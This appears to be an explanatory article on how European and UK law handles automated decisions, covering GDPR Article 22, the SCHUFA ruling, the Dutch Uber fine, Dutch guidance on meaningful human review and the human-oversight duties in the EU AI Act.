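# Mandatory human review of automated decisions, and whether regulators can tell when a system stops serving the public

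## What human review and regulatory oversight are

Governments and companies use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. Many legal systems provide two safeguards. In human review, a person checks an individual decision before or after it takes effect. In regulatory oversight, a public authority monitors the software and the organisation that uses it. The same statute often provides for both, and people often call both "human oversight", but either can fail while the other works.

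### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates the difference. Its software makes 100,000 decisions a year on claims for support. Of these, 5,000 (5%) are wrong, meaning that the claimant would have got a different answer if the law had been applied correctly to the true facts. One small group of claimants accounts for 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions.

A real agency would not have all of these figures. It knows how many decisions it sent out, but not that 5,000 were wrong, because it would have to decide every claim again, correctly, to find out. It probably knows how many people complained, but that is not the same as the number of wrong decisions.

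A reviewer at the agency looks at one person's income record and documents and decides whether the software's result is right. If it is wrong and the reviewer changes it, that claimant gets their money. But the software doesn't change, so it will make the same mistake for the next person in the same position.

A regulator oversees the software, the agency that uses it, and the human reviewers. It examines how many decisions were wrong in the past year, whom they affected, how long reviewers spent on each file, and how often they changed a decision. A regulator with the right powers can force a correction that protects thousands of future claimants, but it may never look at the file of a person who has already been refused money for rent.

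Suppose a person reviews each of the agency's 100,000 decisions a year. One reviewer handles 20 files a day for 200 days a year, or 4,000 files, so the agency needs 25 reviewers. Two versions of this agency could each make 5,000 wrong decisions. In version A, the software has the same 5% error rate for everyone, so 100 of the small group's 2,000 decisions are wrong. In version B, 800 of the group's decisions (40%) are wrong, while the error rate for everyone else is slightly lower, at 4.3%.

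In version A, each reviewer sees about 4 wrong decisions from the group in a year. In version B, each sees about 32, among some 200 wrong decisions of all kinds. A sharp reviewer might notice the pattern, but the files would have to show who belongs to the group, and the reviewer would have to remember the earlier cases and have someone to tell. A regulator with error figures for each group would see the problem immediately, but the total error rate would not reveal it because it is 5% in both versions.

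Perfect reviewers could correct all 5,000 wrong decisions while the agency kept using software that does a terrible job for one group. A regulator might study the agency and correctly conclude that a 5% error rate is no worse than what clerks used to manage on paper, but that finding would not correct any of the 5,000 decisions.

A system can stop serving the public even when reviewers find no errors in its decisions. Suppose the agency programs the software to refuse any claim with a document still missing after ten days. Each refusal follows the rule, so reviewers confirm it, but the agency pays fewer and fewer of the people the benefit is meant to support. This is drift from the public interest, a growing gap between what a system does and its public purpose. It is very hard to detect by reviewing a single file.

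The two safeguards can also fail together. If the regulator treats the presence of 25 reviewers as its evidence that the agency controls the software, and the reviewers approve whatever the software decides, nobody is checking those decisions.

### Who decides, and who can stop a decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Many laws restrict a narrower class, solely automated decisions, in which no human has a meaningful part. In decision support, software produces a score or recommendation and a person formally decides.

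In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in England, gave its officers a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers were still responsible for choosing between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can result in a tool effectively making decisions it was only meant to support, even if the rules haven't changed. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were running on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

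The provider of a piece of software develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. If the benefits agency buys its program from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. If the agency's own staff wrote the program, the agency is both. The distinction matters to a regulator because the organisation that sees a fault's effects may not be able to repair it.

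Writers on automation distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop, but they use the first phrase for very different roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that it covers both a worker who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose distinguishing the two by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the system cannot issue a decision without that person's action, and on the loop if the system issues decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them.

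At the benefits agency, a gate means that no refusal letter goes out until a caseworker approves it. A switch means that the letters go out at midnight unless a supervisor stops them. When staff are overworked, a gate leaves claimants waiting while files pile up, whereas a switch lets decisions go out that nobody has looked at.

One person can have both roles. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The agency could similarly require a caseworker to approve every refusal but let payments go through unless the caseworker intervenes.

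Being in the loop does not guarantee meaningful review, because a caseworker whose mandatory sign-off has become routine is still in the loop. Baum and Laux link effective oversight to being on the loop, where a person can step in and make corrections, but they describe that position as typically necessary, not sufficient. The person also needs the information, ability and authority to act. For the claimant, human review is meaningful when the reviewer has all of these and enough time, and could therefore reach a different result.

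Timing separates review from regulation more clearly than a person's position in or on the loop does. A supervisor who reads last month's decisions and then has the program adjusted is still on the loop in this scheme, but the correction reaches only future claimants and leaves last month's decisions in place. A regulator's corrections mostly work the same way, though the regulator is further removed from the decisions and usually acts later. By contrast, when a claimant appeals and a reviewer reopens the file, the reviewer can still replace the refusal for that person, even though it has already taken effect.

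### Programs without machine learning

The agency's software could make these decisions without machine learning, using three rules written by a programmer: refuse if monthly income is above the limit; refuse if a document is still missing after ten days; otherwise pay. A clerk could apply the same rules from a checklist. The software would still decide 100,000 claims and get some wrong, for instance when an income record lists a one-off back payment as a monthly wage.

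The EDPS counts systems that run on predefined rules as automated decision-making, even if they use no AI. It also wants a welfare system to alert a person when a claim does not fit the criteria, such as when income records conflict with what the claimant declared or when there is hardship that no document shows. A simple rule-based program cannot do that unless someone programs it to. French senators raised the same worry in 2018, during debate on a bill to allow fully automated administrative decisions about individuals. The amendment summarised in Sénat (2022) was based on the risk that such a decision will ignore relevant circumstances because nobody programmed the algorithm to consider them. Its sponsors concluded that public bodies should use algorithms only in cases that require no discretion, which would exclude much of welfare administration.

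A program of fixed rules, such as the three-line program, may fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) but outside the EU AI Act. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that the GDPR is neutral about technology, while the AI Act applies specifically to AI systems.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

These rules began with a scandal over public records in France. In the early 1970s, officials were working on SAFARI, which would use a single identifier for each person across all public records. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that the secrecy around the project did not ease public concern. In March 1974, the newspaper *Le Monde* ran a headline that linked the project's name to a hunt for the French. The government renamed the project and set up a commission that would work in the open.

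The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) looked for people whose freedoms computers had already harmed, and found few. It saw little danger in payroll software, which applies precise rules to objective facts. Most of its fears were about the future, and many concerned linked files and how much the state could learn about a person. It was also alarmed by the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. Results can rest on false data or slanted reasoning even when every logical step is correct. They would still carry authority, and the people relying on them would usually have an interest in invoking it. The commission also warned that officials can lose power to large planning models, even if no one deliberately takes it from them. Specialists build the model, and an official who cannot examine how it works has only common sense with which to challenge a mass of scientific-looking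 figures.

Parliament responded with the law of 6 January 1978, which contained both safeguards. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the *sole* basis for a decision. Everyone gained the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. A later report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, describes the law as a reaction to the linking of files through a national identification number.

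The same law created a regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Its seventeen members took instructions from no one. They could inspect any system on site, demand documents and receive complaints, and they had to publish a list of the systems in use. Unless a system required authorisation by statute, a public body could start processing personal data only after receiving the CNIL's reasoned opinion or after two months without a reply (four if the CNIL's president extended the period). A private firm generally had only to file a declaration. The law required these filings to include details such as the system's purpose, the data in it, who would receive them and how the operator would keep them secure, but not how often the results were wrong. The CNIL could have learned from such a filing what the invented agency's software was for, but not about the 5,000.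 It had the power to investigate them, but somebody would first have had to think of asking.

Some legislators doubted that the regulator would be independent enough to do so. The Communist senators Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe (1977), in *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique*, feared that computers would reduce a person to a stereotyped image and could become tools of a police state. They argued that the commission in the government's bill would not be independent. Under their rival bill, Parliament would choose half the commission's members, and no public body could override an unfavourable opinion. The adopted law declared the commission, the CNIL, independent, but the government could still override an unfavourable opinion by decree if the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, agreed.

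Few countries copied the French restriction on automated decisions until the EU took it up in its 1995 data protection directive. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces Article 15 of the directive to the French law. The article gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" that evaluates traits such as their work performance or creditworthiness. In its drafts, the European Commission expressed concern that people would lose their influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone. It was also concerned that a human decision-maker might give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

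That second fear, that a person involved in the decision will defer to the system, fits the rule badly because the rule applies to decisions with no human involved. Bygrave avoids this problem by reading "solely" loosely, so that a decision still counts as automated if a person approves it without actively assessing the result.

The GDPR replaced the directive and kept the restriction in Article 22. In *Digital Humanism*, Celeste and De Gregorio find a broader anxiety behind the restriction, that machines and economic efficiency might come to outrank human dignity. They see its aims as protecting autonomy, legal certainty and fair procedure. The AI Act then added duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit or public benefits. Levitina notes that the people who oversee these systems must have competence, training and authority.

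### The two questions

The fears of 1975 and 1990 come down to two questions about the invented agency. The first is whether reviewers correct errors, which depends on how many of the 5,000 wrong decisions they overturn and how many of the 95,000 right ones they wrongly change. The second is whether anyone would notice if the system as a whole went wrong, for example if the number of wrong decisions rose to 10,000, or if the total stayed the same but more of them fell within the group of 2,000.

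Human review can correct individual decisions well without showing a regulator whether the system still serves the public. Suppose an automated system makes 5,000 wrong decisions a year, and reviewers who check every decision overturn 90% of the wrong ones. That leaves 500 claimants with the wrong answer. If the system's errors double, reviewers who perform just as well leave 1,000. Inside the agency, the clearest sign of trouble would be the rise in correct reversals from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, which helps only if someone counts them and passes the number on.

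## When the law counts a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a decision doesn't meet all of these conditions, the organisation needs no special justification for using software to decide, though other parts of the GDPR or the AI Act may still apply.

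### The elements of Article 22

The EU Court of Justice reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that binds an organisation even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests a right that people have to invoke. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examines the elements of this prohibition in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion for the minister responsible for taxes.

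A *decision* is any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, whatever the organisation calls it. The regulator argues that, on a narrower reading, a computer could cause serious harm without making a "decision" that the law could restrict.

*Profiling* means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability. A tax office is profiling if it picks out every return above a certain amount because people who report that much often make mistakes. If it picks out the same returns because a different statutory rate starts at that amount, it is only applying the law to a known fact. A system that marks 1% of applicants as high-risk has also profiled the other 99% by putting them in a low-risk category.

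The word *solely* concerns the human's part in the decision. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a person must come between the system's choice and its consequences, and must be able to prevent or change them. To do that, the person must know how the selection rule works and how it affects the outcome.

A *legal effect* is a change in someone's legal position, such as a tax assessment, a fine or a permit. A *similarly significant effect* is harder to define. Under the European guidelines that the regulator cites, it depends on whether a decision could substantially alter someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Having to send in another document normally doesn't qualify, but an unannounced home visit triggered only by a risk score could.

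The hypothetical benefits agency's refusals meet the whole definition if no one looks at them before they go out, because a refusal determines what the claimant is legally owed.

### Exceptions and safeguards

An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

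Human review therefore has two roles in Article 22. If a person meaningfully reviews a decision before it takes effect, the decision is not solely automated. Review afterwards, at the affected person's request, is a safeguard for solely automated decisions. A company that suspends someone automatically and offers a review later still needs one of the three grounds for the suspension.

Dutch law exempts public bodies from the prohibition for automated decisions that involve no profiling, such as awards of child benefit, but leaves each body to devise its own safeguards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this delegation has no force under EU law, because the safeguards are supposed to bind the body that writes them. General administrative law can often supply the missing safeguards if the software complies with it. For example, the system should pass a case to a person if a large,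 unexpected bill might force someone to take steps they can't reverse.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses statistics to predict whether people will repay a loan, and gives banks the resulting scores. A bank employee then accepts or refuses the application, so a person appears to make the decision. In December 2023, in its first ruling on the scope of Article 22 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that the score could itself be the automated decision.

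*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) sets out the court's reasoning. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and SCHUFA produced that result by profiling alone. The result also had a significant effect because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

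The court rejected the view that only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, partly because this would leave a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the refusal counted, SCHUFA would not owe them that information because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

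Oddly, a credit agency's legal position depends on what its customers do with its scores. The same score might not count as a decision if a bank weighed it against payslips and a long account history. The test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the court did not set a percentage for that. Çapkurt points out that the court could apply the test because the banks' practice was known. Where an organisation doesn't disclose how its staff use a score, applicants and judges will struggle to show that Article 22 applies.

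### Public bodies that select cases by score

The judgment alarmed the Dutch government. The tax authority handles millions of returns and benefit claims a year and uses risk rules to choose which ones a person should check. In March 2024, the state's law firm, Pels Rijcken, advised that a profile-based decision to check someone more closely probably falls under Article 22. The Dutch exemption does not cover profiling, and no sector had its own law authorising it. Çapkurt notes that on this view, all risk profiling by Dutch public bodies would have been unlawful.

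The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens took a more permissive view that October. It advised that a public body may select cases by risk without specific legislation if it meets five conditions:

- It has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination is occurring anyway.
- Being selected has no consequences for the person until a human has meaningfully intervened.
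- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects, for instance because the body shares the score with other authorities.
- The person can find out that the selection took place.

The government adopted this advice in December 2024.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens then applied its approach to income tax. If no risk rule flags a return, the software issues the assessment by itself. That is a solely automated decision with legal effect, but the Dutch exemption covers it because the amount comes from the reported figures, not a profile. If a rule does flag the return, an official checks whether the suspicion is justified in that case. The resulting assessment falls outside Article 22, unless the official doesn't know how the rule works. Being flagged normally takes only some of the taxpayer's time and effort, which is not a significant effect. It could become significant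 if the same person is flagged and fully checked year after year.

Çapkurt finds parts of this advice hard to reconcile with Article 22. Preventing discrimination and informing people are real duties, but they don't help determine whether a decision was solely automated. The article also sets no standard for what an official must know about the model. On Çapkurt's reading, the test is whether anything besides the score influenced the outcome. If the score alone determines who gets investigated, the choice to investigate is probably an Article 22 decision.

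This criticism seems right about officials' knowledge of the model. An official could understand a model perfectly and still follow it every time, while another who knows little about it could read the file independently and reach a different result. Knowing how a model works helps an official challenge it, but is poor evidence that the official ever does so.

A system that falls outside Article 22 may still be unlawful. In 2020, a court in The Hague set aside the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, because it violated the right to respect for private life.

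### The Uber fine

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, submitted a collective complaint about Uber to the CNIL, the French regulator. The group represented 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation with the CNIL's cooperation.

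The complaint, which the group expanded in 2021, covered several issues. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. The Dutch regulator then ruled on the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, and fined Uber €824,990,000. This decision, dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later, came six years after the complaint.

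Uber's systems suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. The regulator found that these temporary suspensions were automated decisions, as were temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The EDPB reports that Uber has since stopped the violations.

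Uber disputes the findings. A spokesperson quoted in Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, called the fine disproportionate and said that the company's policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings.

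Whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations is a question of fact, and if Uber is right that one did, the finding on those deactivations fails. For the temporary suspensions, a review after the driver has lost access does not make the original decision any less automated. Uber's better argument is that the suspensions were brief, which bears on whether their effect was significant. But a few days without income can matter a lot to someone who lives on fares.

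Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, saying it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. Sterling describes the fine as the second-largest GDPR penalty so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

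Uber has appealed, and by 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Their safeguards have applied since February 2026.

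Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A "significant decision" is one with a legal or similarly significant effect, which is also the EU's threshold.

Article 22B still bars an organisation from using sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, to take a significant decision about someone by software alone, unless it has the person's explicit consent or meets conditions that include a substantial public interest. The old prohibition no longer applies to most other decisions. A British lender that scores applicants on income and payment history still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but it no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract.

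In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision made by software alone. The organisation must give people information about these decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, so they can change which decisions these rules cover with Parliament's approval but without a new Act.

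### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the EU's version as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, sets out the wording. The new text would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing grounds applies. It would also change the ground of contractual necessity so that an automated decision could qualify even if a human could have taken it.

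*Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

The change to the contract ground looks more important than the change from prohibition to permission. "Prohibited unless" and "allowed only where" cover the same cases if the grounds stay the same, although a court might resolve doubtful cases differently. But lenders, employers and platforms nearly always have a contract with the people they make decisions about, or are about to sign one. At present, an applicant can argue that the lender didn't need to automate because its staff could have assessed the loan, and the proposal would remove that argument. It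 would keep the paragraph on human intervention and contesting decisions, so the applicant could still ask for a review afterwards.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, after at least four compromise drafts. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data, but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the Council accepted the looser contract test.

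Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft in June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, and the current Article 22 remains in force until a new law takes effect.

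### Three hard cases for "solely"

**A score that only orders the queue.** Suppose the invented agency's software scores all 100,000 claims, and its 25 reviewers decide them in score order. A person decides every claim, so the score affects only how long people wait. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not consider a later tax assessment a significant effect, but a claimant waiting for rent money has a better argument that the delay is significant.

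The answer changes if the agency keeps only 10 reviewers, because they review 40,000 files and the software's result stands for the other 60,000. Those 60,000 decisions are solely automated, and the score also determines which files a person reviews.

A pilot in Amsterdam came closer to the first version. Between April and August 2023, the city tested an algorithm called the Slimme Check ("smart check") on 1,582 welfare applications, and it marked 408 as worth investigating. Staff worked through a checklist of six questions on each one before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt thinks that Article 22 probably did not apply, because the staff had room to disagree with the score. The city still dropped the system because it could not rule out bias with certainty, even though the system selected cases more effectively than the manual process.

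**An official who approves every recommendation.** *SCHUFA* suggests that the decision still counts as automated, since the software's output settles the result in practice. But the approval rate alone doesn't prove that the software settles the result. An official who approves everything at the invented agency has let through all 5,000 errors, which makes a meaningful review hard to believe. If the software made only 100 errors, however, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of its results. A court would need to know what the official looked at and whether a wrong recommendation would have changed the official's mind.

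An agency could let its software grant claims but send every possible refusal to a person. A grant has a legal effect just as a refusal does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens infers from two 2023 Amsterdam appeal judgments, on the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber, that a positive result does not remove the protection of Article 22. The test is whether this type of decision could significantly affect people. The regulator adds that the article's Dutch wording hints at a disadvantage, while the English, French and German versions are more neutral.

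There are also practical reasons to cover favourable decisions. The software might grant someone €300 a month when the law entitles them to €400, or overpay them and leave them with a debt when the agency discovers the error. Claimants are unlikely to check the amount when their claim has just been approved. The agency can still automate favourable decisions, but it needs one of the three grounds, most likely a law with suitable safeguards. The regulator expects such a system to look for mistakes in both directions, including those that claimants make to their own disadvantage.

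### The incentive to add a nominal human

Because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions that software takes alone, it gives deployers a reason to add a person who changes nothing. If that person counts as human involvement, the deployer doesn't need a contract, a law or consent to justify automation, and the article doesn't require it to let people contest the result.

Nominal human review also takes little staff time. The invented agency's 25 reviewers, working eight-hour days, have 24 minutes for each file. A single clerk who spends ten seconds on each could finish the year's files in about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. Claimants would be no better protected than under full automation, and could be worse off, because they might lose the right to demand a real review.

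*SCHUFA* answers part of this objection. A bank employee formally took the decision, but the court still found that the score could be an automated decision. It looked at what determined the outcome and rejected a reading that would have made the rule easy to circumvent. By the same logic, a clerk's ten-second review would not take the agency's decisions outside Article 22. The UK's test of meaningful involvement should lead to the same result. Organisations in the UK also have less to gain from a nominal reviewer, because UK law no longer prohibits most automated decisions.

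But the ruling works only if someone can show how the deployer actually decides. In *SCHUFA*, the German judges had already given the court that fact. The Uber decision doesn't test the point, because the Dutch regulator found no human involvement at all. A deployer that wanted to avoid both results could have its clerk overturn a few recommendations each month and then cite those reversals as proof that the clerk exercises judgement. To challenge that, a claimant with only a refusal letter would need the deployer's records of how long the clerk spent on each file and why the clerk overturned some recommendations and not others.

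## What the law accepts as meaningful human review

The word "meaningful" comes from European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, not from the article itself. The guidelines require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture" for a decision to fall outside the article's prohibition. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. The guidelines set no minimum review time, and later laws and official guidance have filled in the details differently.

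### Five conditions

A reviewer can reach a different result from the software only with enough information, competence, time, authority and independence. If any of these is missing, an organisation can still have a reviewer sign every file, but the software's result will stand.

Suppose a benefits agency's software mistakes a one-off back payment for a monthly wage and refuses a claim. A reviewer who sees only the software's income figure will agree with the refusal, however carefully they look. To catch the mistake, they need the payslip or permission to phone the claimant. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of an empty address field. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the blank, but a person who can ask will learn that the address is secret for someone's protection.

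A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the tool. A judge may know domestic violence law well without knowing how often a low risk score is wrong. Police officers and judges in the Basque Country use a risk assessment to estimate whether someone will commit severe violence against a partner. According to the EDPS, they often had too little training to interpret the results, and some reportedly followed the results uncritically.

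How much time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to decide. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to check that a photo shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. The Dutch draft cites research on moderators at a large social network, who typically had a few seconds for each post an algorithm had flagged. That may be enough to recognise a nude photograph, but it is hardly enough to tell whether a violent video is news.

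Staff can have formal authority to change an automated decision but little freedom to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. A trainer warned them not to, "because the Ministry will check it", and some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

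A reviewer also needs some independence, both from the software's answer and from the organisation's interest in a particular result. Someone who sees the label "potential fraudster" before opening a file will tend to see signs of fraud in it. The Dutch draft also gives the hypothetical example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its software designers and reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Those reviewers may have plenty of time and information and still confirm refusals they should reverse.

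### The Dutch guidance

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists the same four headings as the March draft: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft explains each with examples and questions for the organisation.

Under the heading *human*, the draft says assessors (its word for reviewers) should be able to consider facts that the algorithm ignores. In one example, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. If assessors have no room for such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft also calls for human discretion, though it says this is hard to define. In another example,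 software gives a job applicant 9 for leadership on the basis of a cover letter. An interviewer who disagrees has only an impression to set against a precise number, and may start to doubt that impression. One remedy is to have assessors decide some cases before they see the software's answer, then compare the two. In fields such as medicine, where one person may not be able to master both the subject and the algorithm, the draft suggests a team.

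Under the heading *technology and design*, the draft covers what appears on the assessor's screen. A risk score shown in red suggests guilt, and a score of 0.5 means nothing unless the assessor knows what it is based on and how it compares with others. To keep review from becoming routine, the draft recommends measures such as control questions and cases that the assessor must decide without the algorithm. Organisations can also mix randomly chosen people in with those the software selected. This last idea seems particularly good, because it gives assessors a reason to doubt that everyone in the pile is suspect.

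*Process* covers when a person becomes involved, their workload and their power to overrule the result. The draft warns against daily targets but gives no ideal length for a review. It describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person. Although the manager has the necessary information and competence, the alert stays in place because nobody has ever shown them how to make changes in the system.

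Under *governance*, the organisation, not the assessor, must remain responsible for the outcome. It should write down its policy, involve assessors in the design, train them and monitor the results. The draft suggests counting how often assessors reject the algorithm's output, and "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether assessors notice. Planting errors is a better test than counting rejections, because the organisation knows in advance which outputs are wrong. But the draft warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question the algorithm.

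The draft states that it is a tool, not a checklist. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025) reports that some respondents to the consultation doubted the draft's legal status and asked how it would work for opaque algorithms. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the press release for the final version, leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when one significantly affects someone. An organisation could therefore answer every question carefully and still not know whether a court would accept its review.

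In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter dated 8 August, the regulator urged the Dutch tax administration to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22. The finance ministry's memo on the letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), records the regulator's concern that taxpayers selected by the tools do not always get meaningful human intervention.

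### "Meaningful" and "effective" oversight

The EDPS distinguishes between meaningful and effective oversight, which laws often treat as the same thing. Oversight is *meaningful* if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality or a symbol. It is *effective* if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The EDPS offers these as working definitions, not as an interpretation of the law.

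Both definitions refer to better decisions, but the useful difference is that the first concerns the person's position and the second concerns the result. The EDPS adds to its first definition that the person is "empowered and positioned" to monitor the system in substance. The invented agency's 25 reviewers would meet that description if they had complete files, 24 minutes for each and real freedom to overrule the software. They would still be ineffective if they missed most of the 5,000 wrong decisions, or corrected them all but introduced 5,000 new errors.

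A court can examine the conditions a reviewer works under fairly easily, by looking at instructions, staffing and access to files. It would have to know which decisions were wrong to judge whether the review was effective. This is probably why legal tests mostly concern the conditions of review, even though claimants care about the result.

The EDPS adopts four necessary conditions for effective review from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The operator must have a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions". The last condition, which is unusual in discussions of legal review, means that the operator tries to reduce risks to the people affected. Without it, a reviewer who wants to raise the lender's profits can approve an excessive mortgage rate set by software built for the same purpose. A legislature can't make reviewers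 care about borrowers, but it can ban lenders from paying them bonuses for refusing loans.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 mainly governs the product, and Article 26 governs its use. The official texts, in the European Commission's *Article 14* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, impose these duties:

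| Provision | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1)–(2) | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| 14(3) | Provider, and deployer for some measures | Match oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, through built-in measures, measures that the deployer carries out, or both |
| 14(4) | Provider | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system |
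| 14(5) | Provider and deployer | For remote biometric identification, ensure that two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum |
| 26(1), (3) | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, while remaining free to organise its own staff and resources |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
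| 26(4) | Deployer | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| 26(5)–(6) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report serious problems, suspend use if necessary, and keep logs for at least six months |
| 26(7), (11) | Deployer | Inform workers before using the system at their workplace, and inform people when it makes or helps make decisions about them |
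| 26(8)–(9), (12) | Deployer | Check registration if it is a public body, use the provider's information in data protection assessments, and cooperate with authorities |
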